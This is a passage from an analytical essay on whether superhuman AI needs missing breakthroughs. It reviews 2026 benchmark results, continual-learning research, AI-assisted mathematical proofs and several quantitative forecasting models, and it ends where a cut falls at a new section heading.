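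The first version of ARC-AGI, released in 2019, remained difficult for AI systems for five years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and in December of that year an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of compute. Chollet's group released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, after checking that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions.

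| Test | Best AI scores near launch | November 2026, standard setup | November 2026, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 3% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Not needed |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the Fable score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

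ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by how many actions it takes compared with a good first-time human player, rather than by the share of games it wins. The ratio is squared, so if a person needs 20 actions to finish a level and the system needs 40, the system scores (20/40)², or 25%. A system that finished every level with 20% more actions than the person would score about 69%. The models could therefore do more at launch than their scores below 1% suggested, and a model that scores 70% now may be able to finish nearly every level.

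The adapted setup suits OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra's gain in September came from letting it keep its reasoning between requests. In a game with hidden rules, a player who forgets his reasoning after every move has to work out the same things again. Most of the remaining shortfall therefore came from forgetting within a single game, and fixing it took no new idea about learning.

The test's history also includes a good argument for new ideas. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, built a small network, with only seven million parameters, that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 45% on the first ARC test and 8% on the second, higher than most large language models of the time. A year later, language models scored far higher than it had. This is close to the pattern Sutton describes in *The Bitter Lesson*, although the small network used far less computation.

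Strong ARC scores are better evidence of few-example learning than strong scores on most benchmarks, but developers can still train models for the test. OpenAI said it had included most of the public training puzzles in o3's training data. A person trying an ARC puzzle for the first time has had no such preparation.

A model that can learn from a few examples in its instructions may still need a lot of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, perhaps 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of 13. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer. On the contest's tests, which mostly cover grammar and basic comprehension, the first year's winning design beat some models trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn the structure of a language from about as many words as a child hears. No entrant has come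 close to learning physics or law that way, though people don't learn those just from hearing 100 million words either.

Pretrained models therefore partly achieve the learning that builds on itself that Russell wanted. They can learn new tasks from a handful of examples because of what they learned in pretraining, but pretraining still takes a vast amount of data.

### Continual learning and durable memory

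A language model loses a skill it learned during a session when the session ends, whereas a person who learns a new job still has the skill the next morning. Updating the model after every session is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages old skills because the network stores them all in the same parameters. If the old task needs a parameter to be near 2 and the new task pushes it to 5, performance on the old task gets worse, unless the developer mixes old examples with the new.

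Developers mostly work around this with long context windows and saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they imitate an ability the system doesn't have. Dario Amodei thinks a long enough context may be enough anyway. As a rough estimate, someone who reads and listens at an average of 150 words a minute takes in 72,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens, in an eight-hour day. At that rate, a context window of a million tokens would fill up in ten working days, and a year's work would need about 25 million.

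This somewhat understates the value of the workaround, since people forget most of what they hear, and a good set of notes can be much shorter than the experience behind it. But notes store facts better than skills. A person can't learn to play the violin by reading the notes of somebody who practised for a year, and it isn't clear how much office work depends on skills of this kind.

Several research groups are trying to store new learning in the model itself. Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11% with this method, compared with 89% after ordinary retraining, and it learned the new facts about equally well.

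*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as its own teacher. The researchers first put a worked example in the model's instructions, which temporarily makes it better at the task. They then train it to behave the same way without the example. Because the target is the model's own behaviour, its parameters need to change less than they would to imitate someone else's text. The model learned several skills in sequence and forgot much less than under ordinary training.

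Both results are encouraging, but they come from short experiments, and nobody has shown that they would hold up over a year of varied work. Self-distillation combines known techniques, so if it turns out to be enough, continual learning will have needed engineering rather than a breakthrough. Forgetting is only part of the problem, because a system that learns on the job also has to decide which experiences are worth keeping, and most of them come without feedback on how well it did. The same lack of feedback holds models back on messy tasks.

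Continual learning is still the best candidate for a missing idea. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and the best-known improvements since then have mostly been better ways for models to take notes.

### Physical skill

Robots matter for the survey dates, because HLMI covers manual work as well as cognitive tasks.

Russell expected robots to move onto roads and into warehouses with only "modest advances in perception and dexterity". He was roughly right about roads. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo estimates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Russell's taxi driver, averaging 15 miles an hour, covers about 420,000 miles in ten years, so the fleet had driven about as far as 300 such drivers would in a decade.

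Both sides can cite Waymo's self-driving cars as evidence. In 2022 Russell cited them as a success for modular systems, in which separate parts recognise objects, predict their movement and plan a route. Waymo has since moved much of this work into large trained networks but kept some of the explicit structure. The cars can also request advice from remote workers in confusing situations, help that taxi drivers don't get.

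Handling objects has proved harder for AI than driving. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, entrants built systems to control a simulated robot in 50 household tasks, with 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. The winner scored 26%, including partial credit. Real robots can do impressive work on a narrower range of tasks. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it was slow and made mistakes.

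Companies are mainly trying to fix this with more data, because robots have nothing like the internet to learn from. Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of manipulation data, and that its models improved predictably as they trained on more. That fits the engineering view. But LeCun's four-year-old can handle most household objects without help after only about 16,000 waking hours, about a seventeenth of the time in Generalist's dataset.

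A breakthrough in sample efficiency would clearly help here, but it may not be essential, because a company can copy one robot's skill to a million others, so the practice has to be done only once. It is less clear whether anyone can collect enough practice for plumbing and nursing, where mistakes can do serious harm.

### How many obstacles remain

Passing a test of one ability doesn't show how many other abilities are still missing. Toby Ord says one of the most common mistakes in forecasting AGI is to see models go from almost nothing to full marks on the hardest current test and assume that it was the last one. He thinks there could be one more layer of ability to master, or ten.

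The history of computer chess supports him. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 but couldn't hold a conversation. Language models could later discuss poetry long before they could reliably play a game of chess without making illegal moves.

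But the pattern is partly a result of how people make tests. When models master a test, researchers build the next one from whatever the models still can't do, so there will always seem to be a new obstacle, even if it is much smaller than the last. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, the gap is narrowing quickly. The first ARC test lasted about five years and the second about a year and a half, and models beat the third within six months in an adapted setup. People can still find such tasks, but they increasingly have to look in long, messy or physical work, where tests are expensive to run.

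Time horizons have the same problem, since nobody knows which horizon would correspond to AGI. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, and to a working decade about a year after that. Choosing the wrong horizon would then change the date by only a year or so. Assuming that time horizons measure everything superhuman AI needs would be a much bigger mistake. A model could complete ten-year programming tasks and still be unable to learn a colleague's preferences or judge which project is worth starting.

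## Whether AI systems can supply the missing ideas

The argument about breakthroughs changes if AI systems can do research themselves, a large part of which is judging which projects are worth starting. Russell says that nobody can schedule a new idea, but he assumes that people will have to find it. If AI systems can find it, superhuman AI could arrive soon even if he is right about every ability on his list. A company could then get the equivalent of the 1.7 Einsteins McCarthy said were needed by renting more chips.

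"Invention" can mean several abilities, which are easiest to tell apart in mathematics. One is proving or disproving a claim someone else has stated. Another is choosing a good question, which is hard because there are infinitely many true statements and most are dull. The rarest is creating a new framework. Toby Ord's example is Claude Shannon's theory of information, which made information measurable, so engineers could ask how much of it a noisy telephone line could carry. In AI research, the equivalents would be making a given model cheaper to train, deciding which gap to work on, and coming up with the idea of neural networks. Ord said in July 2026 that AI systems hadn't yet shown creativity like Shannon's.

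### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI models can decide which experiments to run. They wrote eight AI research tasks and kept the details secret so that nobody could train on them. In a similar task that they designed but didn't use, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text as well as possible.

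The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports back, so a model can't do well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, to be used within five days. The study recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

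The main measure is a model's compute multiplier, which is the computing the best expert needs to reach a score divided by the computing the model needs. If the expert takes 40 chip-hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

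The quality of the final results improved more slowly. Relative to the experts' results, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. Much of the recent gain therefore came from reaching good results sooner. The slower trend is probably more relevant to the question of missing ideas, because a missing idea would take researchers beyond what they have already achieved.

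Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for improvement. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. On four tasks, the researchers also hid the scoring method, which is closer to real research, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores.

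Jaffe and Sherburn then sorted the submissions by how original they were.

| Class | What it means | Share of the experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | A known recipe with adjusted settings | 20% |
| Composed | A new combination of published parts | 72% |
| Modified | At least one borrowed part with its structure changed | 8% |
| Invented | At least one structural part that is new to the literature | 0% |

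None of the 540 labelled AI submissions counted as Invented, and neither did any of roughly 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts didn't invent anything either, so this isn't strong evidence against AI invention. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to develop a new idea, or the tasks may not have needed one. An AI model did the labelling, so the boundaries between classes are somewhat uncertain.

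The standard for Invented is also high. The transformer might not have met it, because its main parts came from earlier models, although its inventors also changed how attention worked. If a conceptual breakthrough can come from recombining and modifying known parts, AI systems may be closer to producing one than the count of zero Invented submissions suggests. Models have moved in that direction, since Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol.

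TasteVal doesn't test the choice of a problem at all, because people chose all eight.

### What was new in the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a better place to look for invention, because AI systems have now solved some problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. Even Ord found the disproof impressive, because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

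In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. A wave can focus very sharply for an instant, but according to the conjecture it can't stay that way for long, so its focusing is typically much weaker than at its peak. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The equation is new in a way that nothing in TasteVal was. It may turn out to be part of a new framework if mathematicians can use it on many other problems, but so far it is a tool for one proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense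 of them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best-documented example of what people and AI each contributed. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas of mathematics.

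The proof derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem. To find an upper limit on the number of points in a set, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, the set has at most 100 points. The difficulty is that whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

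*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude overcame this problem. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he chose the harder setting to try them in. This led them to chains of theta lifts, which carry functions from one part of number theory to another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

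A person supplied much of the early direction, and Claude supplied some of the decisive steps. Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, so the result might count as Composed or Modified under TasteVal's labels. The work still solved the most famous problem in mathematics, which counts against the assumption that a problem of this size needs a wholly new framework. But the proof may contain such a framework that nobody has recognised yet. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that other areas can use.

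Claude has also worked with much less help. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version had raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 sub-agents, while people did little more than tell it to keep going, according to Scientific American. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* contains the transcript of one sub-agent, which was instructed by another copy of Claude. The sub-agent found that the suggested approach led nowhere and got its result by a route that wasn't in the instructions.

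A language model trained on the literature can use a human idea without anyone being able to trace its source. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof at the time, and OpenAI's announcement started a heated dispute about how much of the credit belonged to people.

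OpenAI's large release of mathematical results on 6 October gives a better sense of the success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it was given. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results took one prompt to one agent. That suggests the model had little guidance while it worked, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check what the other prompts contained. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objects that there is too little detail for anyone to tell whether the method would work outside mathematics.

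These results are strong evidence that AI systems can settle claims that people have stated, but much weaker evidence that they can choose which questions to ask. Erdős, Sogge and Riemann posed the famous questions here. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician had suggested the Jacobian conjecture as a problem before Alpöge and Claude disproved it in July. The August result comes closest to an exception, because Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and Claude instead made progress on a related question, though one that mathematicians already knew well.

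For superhuman AI, choosing the questions may be a smaller problem than creating a new framework. Russell, LeCun and Sutton have already named gaps, and a company could set its AI systems to work on all of them. Creating a framework is harder to delegate because nobody can write instructions for an idea that doesn't exist yet.

### Naam's objections

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that AI research will stay hard even if AI systems do all of it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because as the easy improvements run out, each new generation of AI has to contribute more research just to keep progress at the same pace. He expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, but he doesn't expect runaway progress.

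His most striking figures come from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused all of that increase, each tenfold rise in tokens produced only about 25% more experiments. The comparison is a bit unfair to AI, because experiments also need chips, which extra tokens don't supply. A researcher with better judgment might also run fewer experiments and learn more from them.

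A month later, Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, examined swarms, which are large numbers of agents working in parallel. He found that more agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. For example, if each agent independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 agents and 99% with 500. If the problem needs an idea that the model can't produce, each agent's chance is zero, and adding more agents doesn't help.

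The October release partly supports him, since single agents produced most of it. But it also shows why a limit on swarms may not matter much. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, questioned how important that limit is while the underlying models keep improving. If a new model raises an agent's chance of solving a problem from zero to 1%, a swarm becomes useful on that problem.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, November 2026) collects the arguments on both sides. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI systems are good at, because much of it consists of persistent work and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and a program can check the results. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply in effect that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas are probably getting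 harder to find.

Some evidence also comes from inside Anthropic. METR studied the company's research and guessed that AI caused most of its recent acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of ability, so outsiders can't easily check the guess. The guess also concerns the speed of research as a whole, which AI could greatly increase by writing code and running experiments without supplying any of the main ideas.

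How far the loop is from sustaining itself depends heavily on the model used. Jaffe and Sherburn discuss one by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index has to raise effective research effort by about 17% for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham's group estimated the effect at about 9%, which falls short by a factor of less than two, compared with five to ten for Naam's estimate. However, the group's estimate left out research judgment. On TasteVal, each extra point since December 2025 has made the computing used for experiments go about 16% further. When this gain is included, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham's group considers plausible, provided AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, the loop works only under the more favourable assumptions,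 and it fails once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

That calculation applies a trend from small experiments to all of a leading company's research. It also assumes that progress won't start to require the kind of invention that neither the models nor the experts showed in TasteVal.

### Limited compute and the time to absorb an idea

Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest on the resources needed to check an idea. A computer can check a proof written in Lean without further research. To check an idea for training AI, somebody has to train a model, and a small one may not be enough. If an idea helps mainly at large scale, as the transformer did, a test on one chip might give an AI system little reason to pursue it.

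AI is therefore likely to shorten the search for ideas more than the time to absorb them. If absorbing an idea takes one year of thinking and programming and two years of waiting for experiments to finish, AI systems that did the thinking and programming instantly would cut the total only from three years to two. Choosing better experiments would shorten the waiting. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 held for large experiments, which nobody has shown, the two years would fall to about ten and a half months.

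More chips would help less than these figures suggest if the experiments have to run one after another. With a bigger cluster, a company can try more ideas in each round, but it doesn't get more rounds to learn from. This is why TasteVal measures serial computing, in which each experiment can build on the last.

Ideas from AI systems might also be hard for people to understand. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight and that this one doesn't. Lack of understanding matters less in AI research, where developers have often used methods before anyone could explain why they worked. It would matter more for combining several new ideas, since a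 developer who doesn't know why a method works can't easily predict what will break it and has to use scarce computing to find out.

An idea for training systems on long, messy jobs could be the slowest to test. If one trial means running a café for a year, three rounds of trials take three years, however quickly an AI system designs them. Simulations or short trials could reduce the wait, but only if researchers knew which of them predict success in the long job, and learning that may also require a new idea.

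## Models that turn missing breakthroughs into dates

Anyone who believes superhuman AI needs new ideas can estimate its arrival date by guessing how many ideas are missing (k), how long each takes to find, and how long the field then needs to absorb it.

Modelers usually assume that the search time follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait for an idea is m years, the chance that nobody has found it after t years is e^(−t/m). With an average wait of ten years, the chance of finding the idea in any given year is 9.5%, and it is still 9.5% after 30 years of failure. That fits Russell's claim that nobody can schedule an idea, but it underestimates the chance of success in searches where people learn from failures where to look.

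### Five ideas at ten years each

Suppose five ideas are missing and each takes ten years to find on average. If nobody can start looking for one idea until the previous one is in hand, the waits add up to a mean of 50 years. To finish within ten years, researchers would have to find five ideas in the time they normally need for one. The number they find in ten years follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of at least five is

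1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

If researchers can look for all five at once, only the slowest search matters. With five ideas open, somebody finds one after two years on average (10/5). The next takes another two and a half years (10/4), and so on, which gives a mean of

10 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 23 years

The wait between the fourth idea and the fifth accounts for ten of those 23 years. Each idea has a 63% chance of being found within ten years, so the chance of finding all five in that time is 0.63⁵, or about 10%.

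Suppose the field also takes three years to absorb each idea, roughly the recent lag for ideas that run on existing chips and data. This adds 15 years in a strict sequence, where each idea has to be in use before the next search can begin. It adds only three in a parallel search, because the field absorbs the earlier ideas while it is still looking for the last. Doubling the research rate halves the search times but does not change the absorption times.

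| Assumptions | In sequence: mean wait | In sequence: chance within 10 years | In parallel: mean wait | In parallel: chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ideas, ten years each | 50 years | 0.4% | 23 years | 10% |
| Plus three years to absorb each | 65 years | 0% | 26 years | 3% |
| Plus double the research rate | 40 years | 0% | 14 years | 24% |

The date depends most on whether the ideas have to come in order. Once absorption is included, this makes a difference of 39 years, while doubling the research rate saves 25 years if the ideas come in sequence and 11 if they can be found in parallel. The number of missing ideas, k, also matters more when they must come in order. Raising it from five to ten then adds 50 years of searching, compared with six or seven in parallel.

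Past ideas came partly in sequence and partly in parallel. The transformer depended on attention, and step-by-step prompting depended on large transformers, but LSTMs and convolutional networks developed side by side. If three of the five missing ideas had to come in order and the other two could come at any time, the search would take 32 years on average.

Doubling the number of researchers might not double the rate of discovery, since ideas may get harder to find. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this difficulty, keeping the time between advances about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, so the essay predicts a shorter wait for the next advance.

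### The Median Group's count of insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to base its forecast on the history of discovery. Epoch AI describes the model in a review of forecasting methods. The group listed discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. A user of the model guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model extends the line until the share reaches 100%.

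If people found a share f of the insights in T years, finding the rest at the same pace will take T × (1 − f) / f years. With T set to the 75 years from 1945 to 2020, a share of 80% leaves 19 years, a share of 50% leaves 75, and a share of 10% leaves 675. The numbers Russell gave Aventine imply a share between 55% (12 breakthroughs found, ten to come) and 80% (20 found, five to come). In this model, that would put the last insight between 2039 and 2083.

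The published forecast is much later. It gives a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. It uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that AGI needs more than x times the insights found so far is x^(−α). An α of about 0.22 roughly reproduces the published figures. That value also implies a 50% chance that people have found less than 5% of the insights needed, which is far more pessimistic than Russell's view. The late dates come mostly from this choice of distribution, which the list of past insights does little to justify.

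Epoch AI also points out that the straight line is too optimistic if people found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if a larger field finds insights faster. Recent discoveries have had less time to be recognized as important, so a list like this probably undercounts them. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3%.

### Davidson's count of failed years

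Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what a person should believe about AGI if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that nobody had succeeded. This let him avoid counting the ideas AGI would need. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money.

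He began with a rule that the mathematician Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures, the rule puts the chance of success at the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the following year and about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, which is absurd.

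Davidson therefore made the first year's chance an input, 1/X. After n failures, the chance becomes 1/(X + n). By comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, he settled on X between 100 and 1,000, with a central value of 300. After 64 failures the yearly chance is 1/364, and the chance of success by 2036 is

1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%

Those 64 years of failure only lowered the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. So in this framework, the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away. Anyone whose forecast for 2036 is well below 4% must have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

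Counting effort instead of years raises the estimate, because Davidson expected effort to grow quickly. It becomes 8% if an attempt is a fixed percentage increase in the total years researchers have worked, and 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in training compute. After also giving some weight to AGI being impossible, Davidson reached an overall estimate of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* reports his central estimates of 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

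Davidson also tried splitting AGI into several independent goals, which could be breakthroughs. This raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. The chance rose because he held the chance of success in the first century of research constant. A project with many parts is very unlikely to succeed in its first few decades, so more of that fixed chance falls in later decades.

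The model also includes no estimate of how many goals people had reached by 2020. As Davidson puts it, "For all it knows, only one step remains!" Assuming that several remained could have lowered the forecast, but would have required the kind of judgment about the state of AI that he was trying to avoid. Because the model leaves out such judgments, he meant the 8% as a starting point to adjust using other evidence, and a great deal of that has arrived since 2021.

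Astral Codex Ten uses an even simpler rule to estimate when a single missing paradigm will arrive. Under Lindy's Law, if the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The essay uses these figures to argue against people who think the need for a new paradigm is a reason not to worry about AGI soon. But the same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years, and if several paradigms are missing and have to come in order, the waits add up.

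### Ten steps multiplied together

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) breaks the forecast into ten steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, to be completed by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Invent a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Run it for less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
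| Build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Greatly expand production of chips and electricity | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Their target is AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. That is close to HLMI and much harder than superhuman AI, which needs no robots and could cost far more than $25 an hour. Missing ideas also account for a fairly small part of the pessimism. The two inventions at the top of the table have a joint probability of 24%, and the other eight steps reduce that 60-fold. Someone could accept all these numbers and still think superhuman AI quite likely by 2043.

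The usual objection is that steps like these are correlated, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low an answer. Suppose that in the five-idea model, research is equally likely to be going fast, with an average wait of five years for every idea, or slowly, with an average wait of 20. Each idea still has a 63% chance of arriving within ten years, but the chance of getting all five in a parallel search rises from 10% to 25%. If the first few ideas come quickly, research is probably going fast, so the others will probably come quickly too.

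In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a commenter called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive" and compared it to a mistake about adding random numbers. If five random numbers each have an even chance of being above average, the chance that all five are is 1 in 32. But the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2, because a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, a very efficient algorithm could make up for a shortage of chips.

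One author replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that their unconditional estimates for some steps were far lower. This is a good answer to the objection about correlation if they raised the conditional probabilities enough, but it is hard to tell whether they did. Small errors matter because they compound across steps. Ten steps at 58% each give 0.4%, while ten at 80% each give 11%.

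But conditional probabilities don't help if a step turns out to be unnecessary. If the algorithms were a thousand times more efficient than expected, the large expansion in chips and electricity might not be needed, and the 46% chance of achieving it would no longer belong in the product. The commenter later acknowledged that the step on running costs allows for algorithms much more efficient than the brain, so the objection applies to parts of the table rather than all of it.

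### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much compute it would take to train and when somebody would be able to afford it. She based her compute estimates on biology, and they ranged from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime to that done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI, this range was about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations.

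In its simplest form, the date follows from

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(annual growth)

where growth is in effective compute, so it includes better methods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while actual growth has been about 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of twelve powers of ten would take 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one.

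Most of that error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year but turned out to be about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

The forecast has moved about two decades earlier as a result. Cotra's original median was about 2052. In 2022 she moved her own forecast to 2040, partly because she lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2023 Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up research, with a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

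Cotra distinguished steady, incremental improvement from a "breakthrough" that would make an impossibly expensive training run feasible. The first enters her calculation as a growth rate, and the second as a drop in the compute required. She adds no separate delay for a missing idea. In effect, she assumes that researchers will know how to use the compute once they have enough, so k is zero. But the growth rate includes gains from the transformer, so growth could slow if nobody finds another idea that helps as much.

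The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new paradigm would probably make the calculation obsolete. If existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, people would have decades to look for something better. New ideas would then bring the date forward, whereas in the waiting-time model the need for them delays it. For example, if known methods would take exactly 30 years and the average wait for a shortcut is also 30 years, the expected wait for superhuman AI falls to 19 years. The forecast therefore depends on whether an idea is necessary or merely useful, and people who talk about "missing breakthroughs" often don't say which they mean.

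Compute forecasts have a long and mixed history. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a current successor to Cotra's approach that replaces the biological estimates with METR's time horizons for coding. It shares the weakness of depending heavily on a few inputs. Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that a single setting for how quickly each doubling of the time horizon gets easier can move the model's date for an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for choosing that setting.

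### Why nobody can count the missing ideas

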